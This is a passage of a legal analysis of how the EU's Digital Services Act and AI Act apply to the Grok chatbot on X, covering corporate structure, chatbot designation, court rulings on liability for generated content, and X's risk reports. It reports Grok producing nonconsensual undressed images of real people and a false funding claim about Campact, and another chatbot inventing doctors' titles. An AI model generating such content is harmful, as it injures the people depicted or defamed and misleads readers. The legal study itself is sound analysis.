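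The companies' own contracts are the best evidence on whether the replies and the tab are part of X. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) cover the separate Grok app and website but exclude Grok on X, for which users must accept X's terms instead. (SpaceXSI is the current name of Grok's developer, still better known as xAI.) Offlimits' *Summons in Summary Proceedings* (2026) quotes X's terms for Europeans, which are an agreement with an Irish company that "provides X and the services". A European who tags @grok is therefore using a service that X supplies under its own contract, so X would have trouble telling the Commission that the chatbot is somebody else's.

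Contracts cannot settle what the DSA means, because a company could then avoid the law by rewriting its terms. But the Commission seems to see Grok on X in the same way as the contracts do. Stieffatre (2026) reports in *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’* that the Commission said in October 2025 that large AI models could fall under the DSA if they were integrated into a service it had already designated. A Commission source also told her that ChatGPT resembles a search engine, and that the conclusion would have been different if it had been integrated into a social network "as Grok is".

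The editing button is harder to classify. The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) reports that in March, users could select "Edit image with Grok" on any picture on X, which redirected them to Grok's app or website. They could then post the result back to X with a "Share on X" button. Only the button is a feature of X, since the editing takes place elsewhere, but X supplies the user and the picture and often receives the result. If the term "related system" covers anything outside a platform's own interface, it should cover this editing service.

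The Amsterdam judgment does not settle that point, because the court applied data protection and tort law, not the DSA. Offlimits, a Dutch centre of expertise on online abuse, had sued xAI and two X companies, asking for separate orders against each. The court barred xAI from generating the abusive images. It also barred X from offering Grok as part of its platform while people could use the chatbot to make them, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, which tracks media law. Because the orders were separate, the court could bind xAI and X without deciding whether Grok is part of X.

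The argument that Grok is a separate service is strongest for its app and website, because people can log in with a Google or Apple account and never visit X. SpaceXSI's terms list X among the "third-party" services that can be used to log in. But the separation is weaker for people who log in through X, who agree under the same terms that the company may import their X profile, post history and past conversations with Grok on X.

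Article 34 covers "any systemic risks in the Union" that stem from a platform's service and its related systems, and does not require the harm to appear on the platform. If the app counts as a related system, a literal reading would require X to assess even a nude picture that someone makes in the app and keeps on a phone. That reading is broad, because it would impose the DSA's heaviest duties on an app that may have far fewer than 45 million European users. A narrower reading would require X to assess the app only so far as it adds to risks on X, for example through pictures that users share there.

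The modest reading is easier to defend, but it may not cover some of the most explicit pictures, which came from the app and website. Even if the current investigation leads the Commission to set the limits Vergnolle asks for, its decision may not settle the status of the app, because the case concerns the features X rolled out on its own network.

### The companies behind X and Grok

Different companies provide the network and the chatbot. X Internet Unlimited Company (XIUC), based in Dublin, provides X in the EU, while X Corp., based in Texas, provides it in most other countries. X's developer terms follow the same division, and X's DSA report names XIUC as the service provider in the EU. Europeans contract with an American company for Grok's app and website. Offlimits wrote in February 2026 that it knew of no EU entity designated for Grok.

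Musk controlled X and xAI as separate companies until March 2025, when xAI bought X. In February 2026 xAI became part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026) still named X.AI LLC as the contracting company in April. By late October they named SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC (SpaceXSI), also a Nevada company. Its terms describe X and SpaceX companies as "corporate affiliates".

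The DSA requires the *provider* of the platform to assess risks. If the provider is XIUC alone, an Irish company has to assess a chatbot that its American affiliate develops. This is awkward but possible, because Article 34 refers to systems related to the *service*, whoever owns them. XIUC would need its affiliate's test results and could refuse to offer Grok on the platform without them.

Who counts as the provider is in dispute. A notice on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, summarises an action to annul the Commission's decision of 5 December 2025 against X, a decision that did not concern Grok. The applicant argues that the Commission wrongly extended "provider" to everyone related to X's provider through shareholdings, and that it never validly notified the applicant of a decision designating X. If these arguments succeed, the Commission may have to address its DSA decisions about Grok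 to XIUC alone. It could still treat Grok as a related system, but it would have less direct power over the company that can change the model.

The AI Act avoids some of this difficulty by using the term "undertaking", which can include several companies. The term comes from EU competition law, which treats companies as one undertaking when one exercises decisive influence over another's conduct. In *Akzo Nobel* (2009), the Court of Justice held that authorities may presume such influence when a parent owns all of a subsidiary's shares. The parent can rebut the presumption by showing that the subsidiary acts independently on the market.

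In *Aristrain* (2003), the Court held that two companies do not form an economic unit merely because the same person or family owns their shares. X and xAI could have used that argument before March 2025. They now belong to one corporate group, and Musk has publicly promised to combine their data, models and staff, so they would find it much harder to show that they act independently.

Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment to the AI Act, belonging to the same undertaking matters mainly for X, which the AI Office supervises only because it is part of xAI's group. If SpaceX sold X and the new owner kept Grok, the AI Office would still supervise xAI, but a national authority would take over supervising how X uses the chatbot. Such a sale would matter less under the DSA, because Grok could remain a feature of X, or a system related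 to it, under any owner.

The two laws also describe the connection between a chatbot and a platform differently. The DSA covers "related" systems, while the amended AI Act gives the AI Office authority over systems "integrated into" a very large platform, and its preamble uses the word "embedded". The Grok app could well be related to X without being embedded in it. The rule that makes X's DSA assessment the AI Office's first point of entry would then not cover the app.

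People can complain under the AI Act without answering this question, because the AI Office's online tool accepts complaints about systems that fall under either ground of its authority, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*.

### Designating a chatbot in its own right

If the app is a separate service, the Commission could still impose the DSA's heaviest duties on it by designating it. The app would have to be an *online search engine* or an *online platform* and have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. An online search engine lets people search "in principle, all websites" on any subject and returns results in any format. An online platform stores information at a user's request and disseminates it to the public.

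Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT is a hybrid of a search engine and a platform. When it searches the web, it clearly does what the definition of a search engine describes, even though it returns a written answer instead of a list of links. Recital 119 of the AI Act supports this view, stating that a chatbot can provide a search engine by searching websites and combining what it finds into a single output.

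Lorente and Gardhouse extend the argument to answers that ChatGPT gives without searching the web. They reason that training compressed much of the internet into the model's parameters, which the model uses much as a search engine uses its index, and that both ChatGPT and search engines serve people who want information. This step is the least convincing, because the DSA's definition of an online search engine refers to searches of websites, and a model that answers from its training doesn't search any. Lorente and Gardhouse also note that training leaves the model with knowledge that nobody can trace to specific sources.

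Their argument that ChatGPT is also an online platform has two stages. First they show that it is a *hosting service*, meaning that it stores information provided by users at their request. Users type the prompts and implicitly ask ChatGPT to store them, since they expect to return to earlier conversations. An online platform must also disseminate such information to the public. Prompts fail this test because ChatGPT has no public directory of conversations, although users can share links to them. Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that paying users build with their own instructions and files, usually pass because their builders can publish them for any registered user to find.

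In *Beyond Intermediaries* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Marco Bassini and Andrea Palumbo dispute that chatbots fit the DSA's categories, which assume an intermediary that handles other people's information without editorial control. A chatbot's user provides only the prompt, and the chatbot produces the answer, so its provider looks more like a publisher, which is not an intermediary. Bassini and Palumbo also say that Lorente and Gardhouse concede the lack of public dissemination, but Lorente and Gardhouse concede this only for prompts, not for custom GPTs.

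Lorente and Gardhouse accept that a chatbot's answers do not count as hosted information, so they rely on prompts and custom GPTs to bring the service under the DSA. This is slightly odd, because most of the worry is about the answers. But Article 34 covers risks from the design and functioning of the whole service. Once the Commission has designated a chatbot, its provider cannot leave the answers out of its risk assessment merely because users did not write them.

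Bassini and Palumbo favour applying the DSA, or a special regime based on it, to chatbots and giving their providers the DSA's more lenient liability rules in return. They think it would be paradoxical for X to have to manage the risks of a built-in chatbot while the provider of an equally popular standalone one did not. They also argue that the AI Act's systemic-risk duties apply to models, whereas some safeguards belong in the finished product. If a user talks about suicide, for example, the chatbot's interface may need to show a warning or interrupt the conversation.

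### What ChatGPT's designation means for Grok

*EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine in August, the first designation of an AI chatbot. According to Search Engine Journal, the Commission called ChatGPT a hybrid service and said it qualified because it responds to prompts and queries, "including by searching the web". The Commission did not also designate ChatGPT as a very large online platform.

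On ordinary conversations, Vermeulen and Lemoine write that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They compare it with the Commission's designation of Snapchat, which covered the social network but not the messaging service. They also see a case for treating the chat function as a system related to the search function. The same undefined term may therefore determine how much of both ChatGPT and Grok the DSA covers.

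Lorente and Gardhouse would go further and count every ChatGPT user towards the threshold, because ChatGPT automatically determines when to search the web. But users of the search function alone already exceed the threshold. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reported 120.4 million monthly users of that function in the EU in the six months to September 2025.

The Commission has not designated Grok's app or website. Both could probably count as search engines by the same reasoning, since xAI's privacy policy mentions internet search data. The bigger obstacle to designation is the number of users. Vergnolle cites 83.5 million monthly users for Grok. If that figure is worldwide, more than half of those users would have to be in the EU for Grok to reach the threshold of 45 million. Treating Grok on X as a feature of X makes the threshold even harder to reach, because people who only tag @grok would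 then count as users of X, not the app.

Designation is also slow compared with the flood of images on X, which took less than two weeks. In February the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, hoped to finish the procedure for ChatGPT by the end of March, but it took five months longer. ChatGPT's new duties will begin about 15 months after the end of the period for which OpenAI reported 120.4 million users.

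### Moving a function from X to the app

If X stopped offering image editing on its network and kept only a link to Grok's app, it would still have to assess and deal with abusive pictures that users made in the app and posted on X, as it does with pictures from any other nudifying tool. But if the app is a separate service, X would not have to do an ad hoc assessment when xAI added a new editing function there, and X's yearly audit would not have to examine the app's filters. Researchers could not use the DSA to request X's records of refused prompts, because X would no longer have any.

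The AI Act's ban on nudification would still apply if the chatbot moved to a separate app. The move would matter more for harm that the ban does not cover. If the app made pictures of a schoolgirl's classmates in bikinis and users shared them in private messages, the DSA's systemic-risk duties might not apply, and the pictures might not meet the definition of child sexual abuse material. The move would also matter if the chatbot gave the wrong election date. The company has to assess that risk when the chatbot is on X, but neither law would clearly require anyone to assess it in a separate app below the DSA's threshold, unless the model's provider had to treat it as a systemic risk of the model.

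Safeguards seem able to differ between the two settings. xAI and X told the Amsterdam court that they had tightened Grok's filters in January 2026, both on X and on the Grok website. The judge asked why the measures apparently did not apply to the standalone app. Nobody has shown that xAI left the app out because of the DSA, and it may have dealt first with the versions getting the most attention. But a company under investigation for its network would have a reason to move risky functions elsewhere.

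Moving the image editor from X to a separate app can also reduce harm, because a picture that stays in the app does not appear under the woman's own photograph. To that extent, the DSA's duties no longer apply, because the public spread that justified them has stopped. But a "Share on X" button restores much of that spread, and a button on X that opens the editor leaves the two services barely separate. Where the same group controls both services and has built links in each direction, the Commission would have good grounds to call the editor a related system. That test would not cover an independent editor such as Photoshop.

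A chatbot can also take on the functions of a platform. Lorente and Gardhouse note that Meta has begun to show some users' conversations with its chatbot publicly, which arguably makes the chatbot an online platform. The same argument would apply to the Grok app if xAI added a public gallery of users' pictures. The app would then have to meet the DSA's ordinary duties for platforms, such as handling complaints, but not the systemic-risk duties until the Commission designated it.

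## Who is legally responsible for what a chatbot posts

Who is legally responsible for an unlawful post by Grok depends largely on who provided the post. That could be the user who asked for it, xAI (which runs the model), or X (which offers the chatbot to Europeans and publishes its replies). Whether Grok is part of X determines which risks X has to assess, but it doesn't settle who is responsible for the post.

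### The Hamburg order on Campact

On 6 August 2025 the @grok account answered a German user with a list of organisations it described as heavily dependent on state funding. The list included Campact, a campaigning association. Grok wrote that a high share of Campact's money came from federal funds, and cited a television news programme and parliamentary reports. Campact denies receiving any state money, directly or indirectly. On 23 September the Hamburg Regional Court issued a preliminary injunction that forbids xAI to spread the claim, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach (LG Hamburg, 2025).

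The court held that xAI, as the operator of the account, was responsible for what appeared there, even though a machine had written the post. The judges expected users to give Grok's statements particular weight because Grok's output describes them as based on facts. The court found that xAI had at least made the statements its own by presenting them on its account. German courts use this test to decide when someone who passes on a statement is liable for it as if it were theirs.

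The order is direct authority on a Grok post, but it is limited. xAI made no submissions on the facts, so the court treated the claim as untrue without having to weigh any evidence for it. The reasoning on AI is a few sentences long and does not mention the DSA. The court also did not examine whether xAI or X operates the account in Europe.

### What the hosting exemption covers

The hosting exemption in Article 6 of the DSA covers "information provided by a recipient of the service". A recipient is a person or company that uses the service. A host loses this protection if it does not act promptly once it actually knows that the content is illegal or, for damages claims, once it is aware of facts that make the illegality apparent.

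An ordinary post on X fits that wording easily, because a user writes it and X stores it. A Grok reply does not fit it easily, because the user provides only the prompt, as Bassini and Palumbo noted on Verfassungsblog. Recital 18 of the DSA makes the protection harder for the companies to claim, because it excludes information that comes from the provider itself and hosts whose active role gives them knowledge of the content or control over it.

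X could reply that xAI is also a recipient, because it has an account on X like any other company. X would then only be hosting xAI's posts. But Article 6 does not protect a host when the recipient acts under the host's authority or control. Read literally, this exception may not apply to Grok, because xAI bought X and not the other way round. Still, it would be odd if a corporate group could gain the protection by having one subsidiary write the posts and another publish them. X's argument is also hard to reconcile with its own terms, under which X itself supplies the chatbot to Europeans.

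If a company loses the exemption, whether it is liable depends on national law on defamation, image rights or data protection. Even when the exemption applies, Article 6 allows a court to order a host to end or prevent an infringement. The exemption therefore matters most for damages and for whether a company has to act before anyone complains.

### A false statement about a person or company

The most detailed European reasoning on who provides a chatbot's answer comes from a case about Google. In January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested searching for a German publishing house together with the word for "scam". That search produced an AI Overview, the generated summary that Google places above its search results. The overview began with "yes", described the publisher as known for dubious business practices, and connected it with companies to which it had no link. On 28 May, the Munich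 I Regional Court largely granted the injunction sought by the publisher and a related company (LG München I, 2026).

The judges held that the summary was Google's own statement. The summary evaluated the search results in its own words and under its own headings, and it made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms. Google therefore could not rely on Article 6. Google argued that readers could check the links, but the court answered that nobody escapes liability for a false statement just because others could find out that it is false.

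German courts had previously been lenient with search engines because the internet would be unusable without them. The Munich judges did not consider AI summaries similarly necessary, since ordinary links already help people find information online. Google said it would appeal, and the ruling is not yet final, according to DW's *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (2026).

Four days later, the Berlin II Regional Court (LG Berlin II, 2026) took almost the opposite view. A perfume distributor had objected to AI answers that named cheap imitations of its brands. The court held that users understand such answers as a new format for search results, not as the search engine's own content. It also found that the search engine's operator had no determining influence on the answers, because their content depended on what third parties had published.

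The two rulings are hard to reconcile on control, but the courts faced different legal questions. The Berlin claim rested mainly on trade mark law, where the test is whether a company uses a brand in its own commercial communication. A search engine can generate a sentence that mentions a perfume without advertising it. The answers in the Berlin case also summarised comparisons that existed on other websites, while the Munich summary had invented a connection. According to the law firm SKW Schwarz, both courts essentially asked whether people would understand the output as the provider's own statement.

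By that test, most of Grok's replies look more like the Munich case. They appear under Grok's name and in its own words, often without a list of results beside them. The Berlin reasoning would help xAI more where Grok accurately summarises a false newspaper report and links to it.

A company can also be responsible for the statements of a chatbot that it merely puts on its website. A cosmetic clinic's chatbot had told people that the clinic's two managing directors were medical specialists, with titles that neither held (Eckert, *Liability for AI*, 2026). The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued the clinic, which called the statements a regrettable technical mistake, according to the judgment the association published. On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm found a misleading commercial practice. It held that the clinic would be responsible even if the chatbot had been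 programmed only with correct data (CMS, *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH*, 2026). The ruling concerns unfair competition and is open to appeal, but it weakens any argument by X that only a chatbot's developer can be responsible for its statements.

Legal responsibility can depend on the prompt. If someone asks Grok who funds Campact and it answers falsely, the false claim comes from Grok. If someone writes "@grok, reply that my neighbour is a thief", the user supplies the defamatory claim and Grok repeats it. The wording of Article 6 of the DSA fits the second case much better, although xAI could have built a chatbot that refuses such requests.

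### An edited photograph

A user who asks Grok to undress a woman contributes more to the result than one who asks a question, because the user chooses the woman, the photograph and how to alter it. X relied on this in January when it equated prompting Grok for illegal content with uploading it. xAI has since gone further in the United States by suing a user over images he allegedly made with Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*).

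In the case that Offlimits brought before the Amsterdam District Court, X and xAI also argued that the user generates the picture and "uses Grok as a tool". The judge did not decide whether the companies were liable alongside users, because an injunction did not depend on it. xAI controlled what Grok could do, which made it the appropriate party to prevent unlawful images. Offlimits had shown that on 9 March 2026 Grok still made a video of a real man undressing, without checking whether he had agreed. The companies maintained that Grok could not generate child sexual abuse material, but also that nobody could technically guarantee full compliance. The judge set a penalty of €100,000 a day for each of the three companies, up to €10 million per company.

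The judge never discussed Article 6, so the judgment's description of xAI as an "internet intermediary" is not a finding that the hosting exemption applies. The tool argument seems weak on the wording of that article. The user provided only a request of a few words and pointed to a lawful photograph, and Grok added the nudity that made the result unlawful. The user's intention is a good reason to hold him responsible as well, but not to treat the picture as if he had uploaded it.

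For pictures of identifiable people, data protection law may make the hosting exemption matter less. In *Russmedia*, decided on 2 December 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the operator of an online marketplace was jointly responsible for sensitive personal data in a user's advertisement and could not use the exemption to avoid its duties under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). According to Tech Policy Press' *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content*, the Amsterdam ruling follows the same logic. The Amsterdam judge did not cite *Russmedia* but found that digitally undressing people in images without their consent breaches the GDPR.

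### A user's repost of Grok's output

If a user saves a picture that Grok made and posts it from their own account, the user has provided it in the ordinary sense. X is a host, and the hosting exemption protects it until it learns that the picture is illegal. The user may be liable for publishing it. The same probably applies when the user makes the picture in Grok's app and presses "Share on X", although xAI may still be liable for generating it.

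X therefore has a good claim to the exemption for a picture that a user posts, but not for an identical copy that @grok posted earlier in the same thread. This distinction is not entirely arbitrary, because the companies could have stopped @grok's copy before it was created.

X's knowledge is harder to assess. A computer in the same corporate group made the file, but that does not show that anyone at X knew it was illegal. After a complaint about Grok's original, X would find it harder to claim ignorance of an identical copy. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek* (2019), a case about insults to an Austrian politician on Facebook, the Court of Justice allowed national courts to order a host to remove identical copies of unlawful content and versions with essentially the same meaning.

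### Reporting and removing a chatbot's posts

Under Article 16 of the DSA, anyone can report a specific item on a hosting service as illegal, and this should include a post from @grok. A report gives the host actual knowledge only if it is clear enough for a careful host to recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. The host then risks liability if it leaves the post up.

That condition would often defeat a claim by someone in Campact's position. A sentence about an association's funding does not itself show that it is false, so if X were only a host, it could answer that it had no way of knowing. The Munich court likewise reasoned that if Google had to act only on obvious violations, the publisher would have no effective remedy, because it could not sue the linked websites over a claim they had never made. The court was willing to consider a duty to check that begins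 only with a complaint, but it refused to limit that duty to obvious violations, because Google could compare the summary with its sources.

Several other DSA duties also depend on who provided the post:

| DSA rule | If the prompting user provided it | If xAI provided it as an account holder | If X provided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting exemption for X (Article 6) | Available | Doubtful, as both companies belong to one group | Not available |
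| Statement of reasons after removal (Article 17) | Owed to the user | Owed to xAI | Owed to nobody |
| Suspension for frequent, manifestly illegal content (Article 23) | Applies to the user | Applies to @grok | Has nobody to apply to |
| Ban on general monitoring duties (Article 8) | Covers Grok's replies | Covers Grok's replies | Does not cover X's own output |

X cannot easily combine the most convenient entries in this table. If prompting Grok is the same as uploading, X owes the user an explanation whenever it deletes one of Grok's replies as illegal or against its rules, and the user can challenge the decision. If the account holder is the provider, X should have warned and then suspended @grok once the account was frequently posting manifestly illegal pictures. If X itself provides the replies, neither result follows, but X loses the exemption.

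It also leaves a small gap in transparency. Platforms send their statements of reasons to the Commission's public database. If X removes its own chatbot's posts, it arguably has no statement to send, so the database would not show how often Grok breaks the law.

A person harmed by a post is better placed in the complaints procedure. Article 20 of the DSA lets anyone who has reported content complain if the platform decides to leave it up, and Article 21 lets them take the dispute to a certified body outside the courts. Neither right depends on who wrote the post, though both come too late to stop people from seeing it.

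Article 8 forbids authorities and courts from imposing a general duty on intermediaries to monitor what they store or transmit. It is meant to spare platforms from having to watch all their users. A filter that checks Grok's answers before publication seems quite different, because it examines what the companies themselves are about to say. The Amsterdam order in effect requires such a filter, since xAI can hardly obey it without examining requests to edit people's pictures. If Grok's images counted as users' information, the companies could argue that the order amounts to general monitoring. The judge did not have to address that argument.

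### What the AI Act adds for victims

The AI Act does not change any of this. Article 2(5) leaves the DSA's liability rules as they are, and no article gives a victim a right to damages. The Munich court held that the Act only let the publisher complain to a supervisory authority, in addition to using the remedies it already had under other laws. The judges noted that Google was a "provider" under the Act, but only to support their view that Google was responsible for the summary.

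The Act may still help a victim indirectly. For example, a national court deciding whether xAI was careless could take into account a breach of the new ban on nudification systems. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive to make claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. A woman who becomes clinically depressed after Grok generates an image of her undressed might have a claim under it. The directive does not compensate for a damaged reputation, so Campact would not have a claim.

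The DSA has its own damages rule, Article 54, which lets users of a service seek compensation for losses caused by a breach of the provider's DSA duties. Someone who has never used X may not be able to rely on it, even if Grok was used there to alter a photo of them so that they appear undressed.

### Whether the operator should count as the author

Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, argues that German courts are converging on the view that an operator must answer for what its system composes. Besides the Hamburg, Munich and Hamm cases, he cites a September 2025 ruling in which a Frankfurt court accepted such liability in principle on competition grounds. The courts are converging, but not completely, as the Berlin judgment shows. Vetrugno stresses the operator's control, which is the best argument for his side. The operator decides what the chatbot is trained on, what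 instructions it follows and whether it goes online. A user who asks an innocent question controls none of this, so if the operator isn't responsible for a false answer, quite possibly nobody is.

Opponents fear that operators would suppress lawful speech. In *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the law firm Grünecker warns that treating every generated answer as the provider's statement could encourage overly restrictive moderation. It points out that answers result from the interaction of models, prompts, users and outside sources. Bassini and Palumbo, who would extend the DSA's lenient liability rules to chatbots, want to spare providers, particularly smaller firms, strict liability for what a "black box" generates.

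Grok's scale makes it plausible that liability would suppress lawful answers. Usage figures from 2025 suggest that it posts about four million replies a week. If one in 10,000 contained a false and damaging claim about someone, xAI could face 400 lawsuits a week. The company earns very little from any single answer, so its cheapest defence would be to refuse questions about named people and companies. Users would then lose many lawful answers, including fact-checks of politicians, which are among the more useful things people ask Grok for.

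The Munich court gave this concern little weight. It reasoned that an AI's opinion deserves less protection than a person's because it does not express anyone's conviction and is mainly part of Google's business. That may be right about Google's own freedom of expression, but it leaves out readers' interest in receiving critical answers, whether or not those answers express anyone's conviction.

However, nobody has yet shown that this kind of liability leads operators to limit what their chatbots say. Google told the Munich court that such liability would make AI in search impossible, but offered no evidence. The rulings so far are also milder than the word "author" suggests, because they are injunctions against particular statements or practices. German law does not require fault for such an injunction but usually does for damages, so an operator that took reasonable care would not automatically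 have to pay for every error.

The duty that the Munich court considered is a sensible compromise for written answers. The operator does not have to verify every sentence in advance, but after a complaint it must check the claim properly, even if the error is not obvious. Grünecker thinks this part of the judgment may matter more to search engines than the question of authorship. However, the duty leaves the victim unprotected until the complaint arrives, which is a serious drawback when a false accusation spreads within hours. The Federal Court of Justice may clarify German law if the Hamm case reaches it, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what Article 6 means for chatbots.

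Sexual images need a stricter rule, because a complaint comes only after the harm is done. Over-cautious operators are also much less of a concern here, since a chatbot that refuses to digitally undress strangers blocks very little lawful speech.

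## Whether platform risk assessments cover the risks of a model

Courts and complaints procedures mostly deal with a chatbot's posts after people have seen them, so preventing harm depends largely on risk assessment. The sequence that EU legislators described in 2026 begins with the platform's assessment under the DSA, and Recital 118 of the AI Act presumes that this assessment can replace some of the model provider's own work. Both depend on the assumption that a platform that assesses its own risks well will also find the dangers of the model it has built in.

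The assumption could fail because the DSA does not require X to assess some of the risks of Grok's model, or because X does not assess risks that the DSA does require it to assess.

### Two meanings of systemic risk

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it means the danger that a whole system, rather than a single bank, breaks down. The DSA lists four groups of systemic risk without defining the term, while the AI Act defines it. The table calls the DSA's concept "platform systemic risk" and the AI Act's concept "model systemic risk".

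| | Platform systemic risk (DSA) | Model systemic risk (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The design, functioning or use of a very large service | The high-impact capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models |
| Listed harms | Illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to public debate, elections and public security; gender-based violence and harm to public health, minors and well-being | Harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole |
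| Threshold | 45 million monthly users in the EU, and designation | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations of training, or designation |
| Unit assessed | The service and its related systems | The model |
| Timing | Every year, and before launching a feature with a critical impact | From before release and throughout the model's life |
| Audit | Independent audit every year | No yearly audit; the Code of Practice provides for outside evaluators, with exceptions |
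| Publication | Risk and audit reports, with confidential passages removed | No general duty; under the Code, a summary where it is needed to assess or reduce the risk |

Hacker and colleagues, who prefer the DSA's concept of systemic risk, point out that platform risk under the DSA spreads among the users of a service, while model risk under the AI Act spreads down the "value chain", into the products that other companies build on a model. If Grok's model had a dangerous flaw, the flaw could also affect businesses that use the model through xAI's programming interface, but X would have no reason to mention those businesses in an assessment of its social network.

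The hardest part of the AI Act's definition is that the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Hacker and colleagues consider three readings:

- *The type of risk must be new.* Almost nothing would qualify, because older models already pose most of the same types of risk.
- *The level of risk must be much higher in the most advanced models.* Help with biological weapons would qualify if those models help an attacker considerably more than older ones do.
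- *The capability must be present in the most advanced models, even if simpler ones share it.* Ordinary text and image generation would count, and so would many everyday harms.

They prefer the third reading as policy but think the second is the correct reading of the law. The AI Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, which fits a comparison of levels, and the AI Office's guidelines do not treat ordinary text or image generation as a high-impact capability. The second reading has the odd result that a model can drop out of the class when better models appear, even though it is as dangerous as before and people use it in the same way.

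### Where four risks fall

On the second reading, the two laws divide the duties to assess risk roughly as follows. The AI Act's bans are separate and may apply even where nobody has to assess the risk.

| Risk | Does X have to assess it under the DSA? | Does xAI have to assess it as a model systemic risk? | Covered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images made without consent | Yes | Probably not | The DSA |
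| Election falsehoods | Yes | Only large-scale manipulation that depends on advanced capabilities | The DSA for mistakes, both laws for manipulation |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | Yes on X, but probably not in a separate app | Probably not, unless it amounts to harmful manipulation | The DSA on X, possibly neither law in the app |
| Help with weapons or cyberattacks | In part, as a risk to public security | Yes, if the model is in the class | The AI Act, and partly the DSA |

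**Sexual images**, the harm that made Grok notorious, fall under the DSA both as illegal content and as gender-based violence. They fit the AI Act's definition of systemic risk poorly, because much simpler models can also make them, and the Code of Practice lets providers decide whether to assess them. The DSA assessment of this harm is therefore probably not a duplicate, because it is the only one that either law clearly requires.

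**Election falsehoods** can be simple mistakes, such as a chatbot giving the wrong polling date. Simpler models make these mistakes too, probably more often, so the mistakes can hardly be specific to advanced capabilities. Falsehoods can also be persuasive lies that a model tailors to thousands of individual voters. Signatories of the Code must assess this tailoring as harmful manipulation, and a platform must also consider its effect on elections.

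Emotional dependence is easy to overlook because each message may be harmless. The DSA covers serious harm to mental well-being, and Hacker and colleagues note that its preamble extends this to behavioural addiction. X should therefore consider whether users become emotionally dependent on Grok, the chatbot in its navigation bar. But since July 2025, xAI has offered animated companions in Grok's separate app. If that app is not a system related to X, the DSA's duty does not apply to it. The model duties probably do not help either, because people have become attached to far simpler chatbots.

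The assumption is weakest for help with weapons or cyberattacks. If @grok publicly posted instructions for making a nerve agent, X would have to deal with the post like any other dangerous content. But a private answer can help one determined person without anyone sharing it. A literal reading of Article 34 could include that case, since the article covers effects on public security, but a platform's moderation records don't contain the information needed to assess it. Specialists have to test what dangerous information the model can provide, how much that adds to what a person could find elsewhere, and whether someone can get around the model's refusals.

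Hacker and colleagues propose judging systemic risk by four criteria that do not depend on how advanced a model is: the scale of the harm, whether it damages groups or institutions beyond the individual victims, whether it is reversible, and whether it spreads through complex interactions. The Grok images raise concern on all four. There were millions of them, they discouraged women from taking part in public life, copies are hard to recall, and the damage came from combining an image tool with a public network.

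### What X wrote in its risk report

X's August 2025 report covers July 2024 to June 2025 (X, 2025). By the end of that period, people could edit pictures with Grok in X's mobile app, and an altered prompt had led the chatbot to bring up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. X removed many figures from the published text, which lists posts, Community Notes, audio rooms, communities and live video among its features but never mentions Grok. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned or assessed Grok.

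X's risk assessment does mention generative AI, but as an outside development. X wrote that wider use of AI tools had made people more likely to create illegal content, "which may then be disseminated on our Platform", and promised to enforce its rules however the content was made. This approach would be reasonable for a platform that only hosts other people's pictures, but on X a tool belonging to the same corporate group made the pictures and posted them.

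X rated 13 areas of risk by the same method. It first estimated the *inherent* risk, before any safeguards, from how likely and how severe each harm was, taking into account how many people it reached and whether it could be repaired. X then graded its safeguards, ranking "managed" above "defined", and multiplied this grade by the inherent risk score to get the *residual* risk. It used the residual risk to set priorities from Tier 1 (highest) to Tier 3 (lowest).

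| Risk area in X's 2025 report | Inherent risk | Safeguards | Residual risk | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist content | Critical | Defined | High | Tier 1 |
| Illegal hate speech | Critical | Managed | Medium | Tier 2 |
| Gender-based violence | High | Defined | Medium | Tier 2 |
| Child sexual abuse material | High | Managed | Low | Tier 3 |
| Copyright and other intellectual property | Low | Defined | Low | Tier 3 |

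X thus rated child sexual abuse material a "low risk item", with the same priority as copyright infringement. It described the subject as a "highly adversarial area", considered the harm irreparable, and said it usually suspended offenders permanently. It rated the risk low because it was confident in its safeguards. Two features of the method made that rating a poor guide to Grok's risks.

First, X judged how widely the material spread partly by the share of user reports that concerned it, which was low. But people who look for such images have little reason to report them, and a feature that has not launched produces no reports.

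Second, X relies heavily on *hashes* to detect the images. These are digital fingerprints of pictures that child protection organisations or other companies have already identified. Comparing hashes finds copies of known images, but it cannot find a picture that Grok has just made, because that picture is not yet in any database. X also described its own scanning tools, in passages it partly removed before publication, and some of these tools may recognise new images. Even so, detecting known images well does not justify a low risk rating for Grok, which generates new ones.

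Vergnolle also criticizes X's reports for treating the protection of minors mostly as a matter of checking ages and controlling access to the platform. X counted 381,592 monthly logged-in users under 18 in the EU, based on the ages they gave. But someone can ask Grok to alter a photograph of a child who has no account.

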